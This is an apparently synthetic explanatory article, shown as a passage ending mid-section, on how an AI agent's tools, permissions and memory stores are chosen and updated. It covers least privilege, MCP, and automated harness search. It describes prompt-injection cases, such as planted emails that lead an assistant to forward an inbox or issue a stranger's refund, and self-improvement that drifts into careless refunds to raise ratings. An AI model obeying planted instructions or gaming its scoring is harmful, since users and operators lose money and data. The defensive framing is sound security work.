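# Deciding which tools and memory stores an AI agent may use, and how that set changes as the agent improves itself

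## What an agent's tools and memory are, and what it means to tune them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools and act on the results. A language model alone only takes in and produces text, so it can explain how to refund a customer but cannot look up the order or move the money. Tools let it take those actions, and memory carries information from one task to the next. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes its short definition from the programmer Simon Willison, who says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the model calls in advance.

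Someone or something has to settle which tools and which memory an agent has. Engineers can write the list by hand, an optimisation program can try many lists and keep the one that scores best, or the agent can revise its own. Tuning an agent, in this sense, means changing its tools, its memory or the settings around them while leaving the model alone. (Fine-tuning is a different operation, which changes the model's internal parameters.)

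### The loop and the harness

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. A customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the money back. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, breaks such an exchange into steps:

1. The shop's program sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool takes.
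2. The model returns a structured request, here the name of the order-lookup tool and the argument 4417, with a code indicating that it has stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The shop's program runs the lookup in the shop's database.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. The cycle repeats, perhaps with a search of the returns policy and then a refund, until the model returns some other code, usually because it has written its final answer.

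The model emits requests to use tools, and other code carries them out. The model receives only a tool's schema and output, not the code behind it, so a misleading description in the schema will mislead the model.

Most tool calls run in the developer's application. For a few common operations, including shell commands, file editing and memory, Anthropic publishes a standard schema and has trained Claude on it. The company reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers, where several searches can happen before the developer's program receives anything. Two tools with the same function can therefore differ in how well they suit the model and in whether the developer can step in between the request and the action.

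Engineers call the code around the model the harness. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and what gets stored. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) sums this up as "Agent = Model + Harness". For example, the programming assistant Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it, according to the official documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call much the same layer the scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

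### Context and memory

On each call, the model can use only what it learned in training and what fits in its context window, the longest stretch of text it can process at once. The window has to hold the instructions, the tool list, the conversation and the results so far. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program in step 4 has to send the whole conversation again.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the context window as the agent's short-term memory and an external database as its long-term memory. The long-term part is persistent memory, which is information that an agent writes in one task and can read in a later one. A memory store is a separately addressable body of persistent memory with its own rules for reading, writing and deletion.

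Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how the company's hosted agents can keep information between sessions. By default, each session starts with a fresh context, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends. To preserve information, a developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox (the closed-off computing environment where it works). The agent reads and writes the folder with ordinary file tools, and the harness adds the folder's location to the model's instructions.

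Choosing a store and changing its contents are separate acts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer using Claude Managed Agents attaches a store to a session as either read-only or read-and-write (the default), and uses a different command to add a document to the store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside a store for each user that they can also write to. The platform logs which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can roll a store back to an earlier version.

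Anyone monitoring an agent has to check both which memory stores are attached and what they contain. Suppose the shop's agent writes a note in its store of past cases that customers who mention their bank should get a refund at once. The list of attached stores stays the same, but the agent may now pay out in cases where it used to ask questions.

### The shop's agent in full

An agent's configuration is the set of tools, memory stores and settings it has at a given time. An update is a lasting change to the configuration or to the contents of memory. The shop's agent has three tools and one memory store, and each can change in its own way.

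| Part | What it does | One possible update |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Returns the items, price and delivery status for an order number | The tool starts to return the courier's tracking record as well |
| Policy search | Finds passages in the shop's written returns policy | A new description tells the model to search before every refund |
| Refund | Pays money back to the customer's card | The limit without a manager's approval rises from €50 to €100 |
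| Store of past cases | Holds notes on earlier complaints and how they ended | The agent adds a note on how it resolved a case of a parcel lost in transit |

The refund tool makes the example useful because a bad update to it, or to the notes the agent reads before using it, costs the shop money it may not get back, whereas a bad update to order lookup wastes time.

The line between tools and memory is less firm than it looks in the table. If the agent works out a good routine for orders that arrive in two parcels, it could save the routine as a page of instructions in its memory store or as a small program that it calls as a tool. Either way, the result is a skill, a saved procedure that the agent can reuse in later tasks. Ren and colleagues define a skill by the change it makes to the agent and treat where it is stored as secondary. They also separate skills that act on the task, such as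 the two-parcel routine, from skills that act on the agent itself, such as a procedure for writing new tools. When an agent improves a skill of the second kind, it also changes how it can modify itself later.

### How tools get connected

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and later donated to a fund under the Linux Foundation, replaces those connectors with a shared format. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client inside the AI application fetches the list of tools and sends the model's calls to the server. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the current version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the project's main software libraries.

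Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example. The client requests the list of tools, and the server returns one entry with the name `get_weather`, a plain-English description and a schema with one required input, the location. The client then calls `get_weather` with the location "New York", and the server returns the temperature and conditions as text. The shop could offer order lookup in the same way.

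The Model Context Protocol specification includes several rules that affect who controls an agent's tools. The list of tools may change over time, and a server can notify clients when it does, so an agent can gain or lose a tool without its operator editing any code. A server can also use the authorisation sent with a request to return only the tools the caller has permission to use. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

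The current version, dated 28 July 2026, adds an expiry time to tool lists so that clients can keep a copy. In the weather example, the expiry time is five minutes. A client that relies on its copy can keep showing the model a tool for a few minutes after the server has withdrawn it.

The Model Context Protocol covers only the exchange of context. It standardises how tools connect to an application, but leaves open how the application uses its model and which tools an agent should have.

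### Three things that "access" can mean

When an engineer says an agent "has access to" refunds, they could mean that the harness shows the model a refund tool, that the rules permit the agent to issue refunds, or that the agent is actually able to issue them.

The harness shows the model a list of tool definitions in the context window. The shop might leave the refund tool off this list while a customer is only asking about delivery times. The agent still has permission to make refunds, but nothing in the model's context mentions the tool.

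Authorised access is what the rules permit the agent to use. Seeing the name of something does not authorise the agent to use it. The Model Context Protocol guidance applies this principle to identifiers that a server hands out, such as a shopping-basket number. Where callers have to log in, it recommends that the server treat the number only as a name and check the caller's authorisation every time a call uses it. By the same reasoning, typing in a stranger's order number should not be enough for a customer to get the stranger's refund.

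Reachable access is what the agent can actually use, whether or not anyone meant to permit it. If the shop's rules cap refunds at €50 but the payment system behind the tool accepts any amount, a €500 refund is reachable but unauthorised. General-purpose tools widen the gap between reachable and authorised access the most. An agent given a shell to tidy up spreadsheets can reach whatever the machine's stored passwords open, even though the shell adds only one harmless-looking line to the tool list. The security rule of least privilege, that a program gets only the access its task requires, is useful only if it limits reachable access, so code outside the model has to enforce it.

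### The formal description

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the parts of an agent and the changes to them into one notation. They write an agent system as

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

- $\Pi$ is the whole agent system.
- $\Gamma$ is the architecture: the order in which the steps, or nodes, of the system run, and how several agents work together if there are several.
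- $\psi_i$ is the language model at node $i$.
- $C_i$ is the context at that node, made up of a prompt $P_i$ (the instructions) and a memory $M_i$.
- $W_i$ is the set of tools available there.

The shop's agent has one node. Its $\Gamma$ is the plain loop, $\psi$ is the model the shop rents, $C$ holds the service instructions and past cases, and $W$ holds order lookup, policy search and refunds.

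An agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its next action based on what it has observed. Gao and colleagues make the policy depend on the model and the context, which includes memory, $\theta_i = (\psi_i, C_i)$. The tools determine which actions are available. In this formalism, adding a memory makes some existing actions more likely, while adding a tool makes new actions possible. In practice, a tool can also affect the policy through the context, because its description sits in the context window and can influence the model even when the model never calls the tool.

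A task $\mathcal{T}$ pairs an environment with a goal, such as the customer's account and a complaint to resolve. Working on it produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of observations and actions, and some feedback $r$, which may be a score or a written comment and may come from outside or from the agent's own assessment. A self-evolving strategy $f$ takes these and returns a new system:

$$f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi' = (\Gamma', \{\psi_i'\}, \{C_i'\}, \{W_i'\})$$

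In words: take the agent as it stands, what it did and how that went, and produce the next version of the agent. Any of the four parts may differ afterwards. Tuning as defined above is the special case in which $\psi$ stays fixed. Applying $f$ after each task gives a chain, $\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$, and the designer looks for the $f$ with the highest total score over the tasks:

$$\max_f \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

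The utility function $U$ scores each version of the agent on its performance on a task. Gao and colleagues let $U$ combine task feedback with measures such as accuracy, completion time or robustness. Anything the designer leaves out of $U$ doesn't affect the score. If a shop scores its agent only on customer ratings, for example, the agent can score very well by giving careless refunds. This is one route to misevolution, which is self-improvement that drifts into unintended or harmful behaviour.

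The notation omits two distinctions that matter here. $W_i$ is the set of "available" tools, and does not separate those the model sees, those it may use and those it can reach. $M_i$ combines the choice of store with the store's contents. Ren and colleagues divide the system a little differently and class safety constraints as control logic, along with routing and scheduling. Updates can rewrite control logic in their scheme, so an agent is not automatically prevented from changing its own constraints.

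### When changes happen, and which count as self-improvement

Gao and colleagues distinguish changes made while the agent is working on a task from changes made between tasks. The shop's agent makes a within-task change when policy search returns nothing and it revises its plan. It makes a between-task change when it reviews the day's complaints and writes down what it learned. Agents also change when their makers ship a new release. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter which tools an agent has, how it handles context and when its loop stops, without any change to the model. It also notes that developers change harness code much faster than they retrain models.

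Under the survey's definition, an update counts as self-evolution only if it meets three criteria. It must depend on experience and target the agent's own limitations. It must have a persistent effect on the agent's policy. And the system must have some way to explore or start learning on its own, even if it also uses data people collected beforehand.

The plan that the agent revised mid-conversation fails the persistence criterion because it is lost when the context ends. The lesson that the agent chose to write into its store meets all three criteria. A nightly script that copies every transcript into the store doesn't qualify, because its schedule is set from outside and it doesn't look for weaknesses. A release that engineers wrote also fails, even if they first spent a week reading the agent's transcripts, because the engineers did the learning. An optimiser that scores hundreds of tool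 lists on the agent's recorded tasks and installs the best one is harder to classify. It learns from experience and its effect lasts, but the definition leaves open whether the optimiser is part of the system, and therefore whether the system started its own learning.

A change an agent makes during a task may last or may be discarded afterwards. The shop's agent can write a note to its memory store in the middle of a conversation, and the note will still be there tomorrow. Gao and colleagues cite one method in which a model writes training instructions for itself during a task and keeps the new parameters, and another in which the model makes a temporary update and then resets. They also include methods that don't strictly meet their criteria. For example, their chapter on within-task self-evolution covers agents that only rewrite a plan when something unexpected happens in the environment.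 They say they include these because the field is young, and they arrange methods along a range from "proto-evolution", such as prompting driven by feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which an agent diagnoses and reconfigures itself without people. They call such full autonomy an aspiration, not the current norm.

### Who should decide

There are four main views on who should make these changes. The first is that people should fix the tools and stores in advance and give the agent only what its task requires. The second is that an optimiser should choose them, because it can compare far more configurations than an engineer has time to try. The third is that the agent should write its own tools and manage its own memory, because it is the first to run into whatever is missing. The fourth is that who proposes an update matters less than whether it passes a gate, a test required before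 the update takes lasting effect. Much of the disagreement is about three questions that evidence can address: whether added tools and memory make an agent more reliable, whether it still behaves safely after the changes, and whether people can still tell what it is allowed to do.

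## The case for a set fixed by people

People who want to fix an agent's tools and memory in advance expect the model to make mistakes, some of them caused by attackers. The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first again in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises assuming that such an attack will eventually succeed and limiting what the model can do when that happens.

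If that assumption is right, the worst an agent can do depends on what it can access, whatever made it go wrong. An engineer can list that access and reduce it before the agent runs, even though nobody can predict everything a cleverly written email might cause the model to do.

A fixed set also makes the agent more predictable. The limits are the same on every run, so a tester can check them one by one, and an agent that behaves oddly still stays within them. A person can also be held accountable for each permission. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents chain actions across systems without a person approving each step. It warns that an agent without a managed identity (an account that administrators control) and narrow roles may read or change data that nobody meant it to touch. When the agent has its own account, an administrator can look up its roles and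 ask whoever assigned them why.

### OWASP on excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes of the weakness that lets a wrong or manipulated model output lead to a damaging action. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools, or functions inside tools, that its job doesn't need. Excessive permissions means its tools have more rights on other systems than the job needs, as when a tool for reading a database can also delete from it. Excessive autonomy means the agent can take a high-impact action without anyone confirming it.

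OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. It only needs to read mail, but the developer picked an extension that can also send it. An attacker sends an email instructing the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, using a read-only login to the mail service, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. None of these fixes depends on detecting the attack. Limiting how many emails the assistant can send per hour would only reduce the damage.

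Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. In the press release, OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calling for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". The ranking is based partly on expert judgement. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, which OWASP says is because security teams already work hard to prevent it.

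### Writing down the set of tools

For the online shop's customer-service agent, a full specification has five parts.

1. **Allowed tools.** The shop lists order lookup, policy search and refunds, and its software blocks everything else by default. OWASP advises developers to remove tools left over from trials and to avoid open-ended ones. An agent that has to write a file should get a file-writing tool instead of a shell.
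2. **Limits on arguments.** The refund tool accepts amounts up to €50. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives similar advice for phone apps, where developers should validate the inputs the model generates for a call before anything runs.
3. **The acting user's own permissions.** When the agent works for a customer, it can open only that customer's orders. OWASP warns against tools that serve one user but log in with an account that can open everyone's files.
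4. **Expiry.** The right to refund an order lapses when the case closes. Checking every call does not achieve this by itself, because a leftover permission passes the check each time. *CreepScope* (2026) accordingly treats authorisation of single calls and least privilege over the life of a grant as different properties.
5. **Approval for named actions.** A manager has to confirm any refund above €50.

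*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies least privilege to the data a tool returns and to delegation. The shop could strip card numbers from the order before the model sees it. If the agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only the access that part requires.

### An instruction in the prompt and a refusal by the service

The shop could also write "never refund more than €50" in the agent's instructions. That sentence would be in the context window with the customer's message, and both would influence what the model does next. The instruction would make a larger refund less likely. If the payment service rejects any amount above €50, the agent can't issue a larger refund through that service, however persuasive the customer's message is.

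IBM's *AI agent security best practices guide* shows the first approach in code. The sample agent's prompt includes notes telling it to ignore anyone who tries to replace its rules. IBM calls these notes "soft guardrails" and concedes that they do not strictly enforce security. Models also do not reliably choose the less powerful tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time.

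Code outside the model can still check the wrong thing. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three software kits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools the model gets, but by default they do not check whether the agent has authority to make a particular call with its actual arguments. With defaults like these, a sentence planted in a complaint could lead the shop's agent to refund a stranger's order, because the refund tool is on the list and no code checks the order number. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

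### One request from login to database

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* puts the principle in one line: the agent is "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". It coordinates the calls, and other services decide who may see what. The worked example is a chat assistant that staff in Sales and Finance share, although each department may see only its own records. When a Sales employee asks about the fourth-quarter pipeline, the request goes through these steps:

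1. The employee logs in. The identity service issues signed tokens, which are short digital documents that name the employee and their department. Anyone who alters a token breaks its signature.
2. The chat program sends the question and the tokens to the platform that hosts the agent. The platform checks the signature, the expiry time, the issuer and the department. If any check fails, it rejects the request before the agent's code runs.
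3. The agent has no access to the customer database. Its own role permits it only to pass the employee's token to a credential service and ask for temporary access.
4. The credential service checks the token again and returns credentials that last 900 seconds and carry the label "Sales". The label comes from the signed token, so the agent's code cannot change it.
5. The agent queries the database with those credentials. The cloud's permission system compares the label with the section of the table that the query asks for, and allows reading in the Sales section only.
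6. The database returns the records, and the model writes an answer from them.

If a planted instruction made the agent request Finance invoices at step 5, the permission system would refuse the call regardless of the model's state. But the credentials cover all Sales records in the table for 15 minutes, even when the employee asked about a single contract, so a manipulated agent could read the rest of the department's records in that time. The design limits the agent to what the user may see, which is usually much more than the task needs.

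AWS also acknowledges an exception. Agents search its knowledge bases by meaning, and the agent's own code filters the documents by the user's department. The permission system cannot check that filter. AWS recommends a separate knowledge base for each department when a company needs stricter isolation.

### Writing down the rules for a memory store

A memory store needs the same treatment, with more care over who can write to it.

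The shop would start by splitting its store of past cases in two. One part holds notes about individual customers, and AWS's database pattern suits this part well. The shop files each note under a customer number, the agent gets temporary credentials labelled with the current customer's number, and the database rejects any query for another customer's notes. If a filter in the agent's code did this instead, customers would normally see no difference, but one bug or successful injection could expose the whole store.

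The other part holds general lessons, such as how to handle parcels lost in transit. Every conversation can read it, so a planted note here would do the most harm. As with Anthropic's organisation-wide stores, the agent should read this part but not write to it. Staff add lessons after reading the cases. The agent may add notes to the current customer's file. If a deceptive complaint leads it to write something false there, the note can reappear only in that customer's later conversations.

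Retention limits work best as a rule in the database. Each note carries a date, and a scheduled job deletes it after, say, a year. The agent doesn't need permission to delete notes, and withholding it prevents an attacker from using the agent to destroy evidence. When a customer asks the shop to erase their data, staff delete everything under that customer's number. This misses any detail that someone copied into the general lessons, so the shop must either strip personal details before copying or record which cases each lesson came from.

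### Effective access for one customer

What the agent may do at any moment is the overlap of three sets:

$$E = G \cap U \cap T$$

$G$ is what the shop has granted the agent, $U$ is what the current user may do, and $T$ is what the task needs. Suppose order 4417 contained a lamp for €38 and a shade for €20, and only the lamp arrived broken.

| | Granted to the agent | Open to this customer | Needed for this task | Effective access |
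|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Any order | The customer's own orders | Order 4417 | Order 4417 |
| Policy search | Whole returns policy | Whole returns policy | Rules on damaged goods | Rules on damaged goods |
| Refund | Up to €50 on any order | Up to the price paid on their own orders (€58 on order 4417) | €38 on order 4417 | Up to €38 on order 4417 |
| Customer notes | Read any, add to any | Read and add to their own | Read their own | Read their own |

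Each column blocks something the others would allow. The customer's permissions prevent a refund on a stranger's order, and the task limit prevents a refund for the undamaged shade. If the lamp had cost €80, the grant would have stopped the refund at €50, and the agent would have had to ask a manager.

The shop already has the data for $G$ and $U$, and the AWS design enforces both. $T$ is harder because it changes with every message. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a similar scheme, with a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that judges what the task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. Noyan objects to the usual practice of giving an agent every tool its role might need, arguing that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have.

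### Systems that write the limits for each task

Nobody can hand-write $T$ for every request, so researchers have built systems to work it out.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, rely on permissions that online services already publish. Many services use OAuth, a standard for letting one program act on a user's account without the password, and divide access into scopes. Each scope unlocks certain operations. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every planned operation:

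$$\min \sum_{v} \mathrm{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{v \text{ covers } e} x_v \geq 1 \text{ for each operation } e$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if MiniScope requests scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it unlocks. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a higher total weight, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be unlocked by more than one scope. MiniScope then prompts the user to allow the new scopes once, for the session, or always, or to refuse them. It holds the real credentials itself and checks each call against the permissions the user has granted.

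Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the minimum set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. The stronger models mostly erred by granting too much access. MiniScope added 1–7% to the running time. On tasks across several applications, a request took about 5.2 seconds with MiniScope versus 20.5 seconds when GPT 5 chose the scopes.

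These tests cover the size of the permissions, speed and user effort, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope also works only at the level of scopes, so if the user has allowed the agent to send mail, it will not prevent the agent from sending mail to an attacker.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does control the arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes a first policy that permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which the model may or may not follow.

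Progent compares each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ permits, the change takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, does the comparison without a language model. Permission to read mail and post to Slack needs approval, as would permission to forward the inbox. A change that only limits the Slack posts passes without approval, so between approvals the agent's permitted actions can only shrink.

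Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of planted instructions, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as good at their legitimate tasks. An alternative that removed whole tools and ignored arguments did worse at both stopping attacks and preserving performance on legitimate tasks, which supports limiting arguments.

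Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so these figures mostly reflect how well GPT-4o writes policies and are little evidence of how well the approval rule works. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, lowered the attack success rate to 2.5%. Having a person review the first policy and every expansion lowered it to 0%, and only 6% of updates were expansions. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, and rules written by people who knew which tools to trust brought those to 0% as well. There is less room for improvement with models that resist injection better. Without Progent, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, compared with 0.5% with it.

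Setting limits early offers another protection. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a ceiling on a coding agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output, and sub-agents draw their authority from that ceiling. An attacker's text in the files comes too late to influence the ceiling, but so does legitimate information that nobody expected.

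*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed way to evaluate such systems, which makes them difficult to compare. It recommends that tests measure false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a fixed set is that nobody can foresee every need. For example, a customer might report receiving somebody else's parcel when the agent has no tool for sending a courier to collect it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that useful agents need authority that can change. Defenders of fixed sets can accept this, since a set can start small and grow on request. The Model Context Protocol recommends this approach for scopes, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). But asking for approval interrupts users. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three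 months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. The simulation involved no real people, so it cannot show how carefully users would read prompts after seeing many of them. Zhu and colleagues expect some users to approve too much.

Upkeep is a second problem. Slack alone has 247 operations and 84 scopes in the MiniScope data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees are only as good as its rules, and people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. It adds that malicious tool output may lead an update to loosen the restrictions, which remains possible wherever the approver accepts everything. Models make mistakes with permissions too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both left out permissions a task needed and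 granted ones it didn't. A missing permission causes a refused call that someone will complain about, while an unnecessary one can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. That is a good reason to block by default and add permissions when they prove necessary.

Critics can also point out that grants stay too broad in practice, even at companies with good reason to get them right. Zhu and colleagues found six over-privileged connectors among those they examined for ChatGPT and Claude in 2025. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could change and delete mail although its interface advertised only reading. This counts against the claim that people will keep permissions small, but it also shows an advantage of writing them down, because Zhu and colleagues could compare what the connector requested with what it needed and identify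 the excess. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that "small" can be ambiguous, because a task may have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. The shop's agent could trace a parcel by reading either the customer's full order history or the courier's records for that day, and somebody has to judge which is less intrusive.

The objection that defenders of a fixed set answer least well is that an agent can use access everyone agrees it should have to do something nobody meant to allow. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, by a co-founder of the security company Token Security, describes a retail assistant with no access to personal data. When asked which customers are likely to cancel, it identifies individuals by combining activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories, and each step is within the rules.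 *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises the related problem that permissions spread over several agents can combine into something nobody would have granted to one. Noyan's forbidden combinations help only where someone has thought of the combination beforehand. Defenders can also point to the remedies in the TechRadar article, which include authorisation that adapts while the agent runs and human approval for high-risk actions. These controls are also outside the model, so they support the case for enforcement by people, but adopting them means giving up a list that stays the same from one task to the next.

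## The case for automatic search over configurations

The shop's engineer could list three tools in an afternoon, but working out how the agent should use them together with its store of past cases is much harder. Suppose the engineer changes the harness to show the model the five most recent cases instead of the five most similar to a new complaint. No error appears, but several steps later the agent refunds a customer who would have preferred a replacement, because none of the five recent cases involved a replacement. To fix this, the engineer has to trace the refund back to the rule that selects cases, which ran before the model generated any text.

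Supporters of automatic search want a program to choose the agent's configuration. People supply a goal, a set of tasks and a way to score them, and the program proposes configurations, runs them on the tasks and keeps the best. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which scores differed by a factor of six depending only on the harness around a fixed model. According to the paper, engineers still mostly improve harnesses by hand, by looking at failures and trying a few designs. Far more designs are possible. Ten optional tools and four rules for choosing past cases give $2^{10} \times 4 = 4{,}096$ configurations, even without changes to the tool descriptions.

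Computer-vision researchers once designed by hand the features that a program looked for in an image, but learned features eventually did better. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, expect learned agent designs to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because vision systems had far more examples to learn from. The searches below use between 10 and 250 tasks, so an optimiser can more easily fit the quirks of its sample.

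### Early searches over tools and agent designs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights*, treated an agent's tools the way ordinary training treats a model's parameters. The language model that runs the agent stays fixed. A program they call AgentOptimizer, which also uses a language model, edits the tools to lower the failure rate on some training tasks:

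$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{F} \subset \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{Loss}(S_{\mathcal{F}}, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function the optimiser could write, $S_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the agent with the tool set $\mathcal{F}$, and the loss is the share of training tasks $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}$ that the agent fails. In each round the agent attempts all the training tasks. AgentOptimizer reads the record of these attempts and adds, revises or removes one function at a time. If the new tools do worse, the program restores the old ones and shows AgentOptimizer the failed version in the next round. The program stops after several rounds without improvement.

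On GAIA, a set of general real-world questions, this training raised a GPT-4 agent's score from 16% to 23% on 100 test questions. The agent had trained on only ten questions, and its correct answers on those rose from one to three. Gains on so few training examples did not always carry over to the test. In algebra, the same agent solved two more of its 20 training problems but one fewer of the 80 test problems. Restoring the old tools after a bad round could not prevent this drop, because the program scored each round on the training problems.

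Hu and colleagues widened the search from the tools to the program around the model. They divide such a search into three parts: a search space of possible agents, an algorithm for exploring it, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. In their own method, Meta Agent Search, a model writes new agents as code. The model sees an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, implements it and checks twice that it is novel. The program then scores the new agent on validation questions and adds it to the archive. Because code can express any procedure, the search could in theory find any combination of prompts, tools and steps.

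In a run on visual puzzles, the best agent used a feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of these ideas scored well when first tried, so a search that kept only its current best agent would have lost them. Hu and colleagues report that agents found by search beat hand-designed agents by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4% on a mathematics test.

Two other early methods searched smaller spaces. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) and *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describe AgentSquare as a method that builds agents from separate modules, such as planning and memory, and searches for good combinations. AFlow arranges a fixed set of operations into a workflow. According to *HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it does not change the agent's main loop, how the agent handles state, or its tool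 interfaces. AFlow's developers tested it on questions, mathematics and code that an agent can answer in a single turn. For the shop, AFlow could add a step that checks an answer, but it could not change how the agent looks up an order.

### How Meta-Harness works

Meta-Harness searches over the full code of a harness. Lee and colleagues look for the harness with the highest expected score, which in symbols is

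$$J(H) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,], \qquad H^* = \arg\max_{H} J(H)$$

- $H$ is a harness, $J(H)$ is its expected score, and $H^*$ is the best harness.
- $x$ is a task, drawn at random from those the agent will face.
- $\tau$ is what happens when the language model, which never changes, works on $x$ inside $H$. It is random, since the same model can act differently on two attempts.
- $r(\tau, x)$ is the score for that attempt.

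The goal is to find the harness with which this model scores highest on average over tasks nobody has seen yet. The program has to estimate that average from the search set, the tasks it uses to score candidates.

1. People supply some starting harnesses. The program runs each on the search set and saves its code, its scores and its execution traces in a folder. A trace records the prompts, tool calls, outputs and changes of state in a run.
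2. A coding agent, the proposer, looks through the folder with ordinary file commands and writes one or more new harnesses. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6.
3. A quick check rejects any harness that does not fit the required interface.
4. A separate program runs the remaining harnesses on the search set and saves the results in the same folder.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the harnesses on the Pareto frontier. When the aims are accuracy and a short context, a harness is on the frontier if no other does better on one without doing worse on the other.

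A typical run takes a few hours and tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. Those 60 are about 1.5% of even the 4,096 configurations above, so the method depends more on proposing good harnesses than on trying many.

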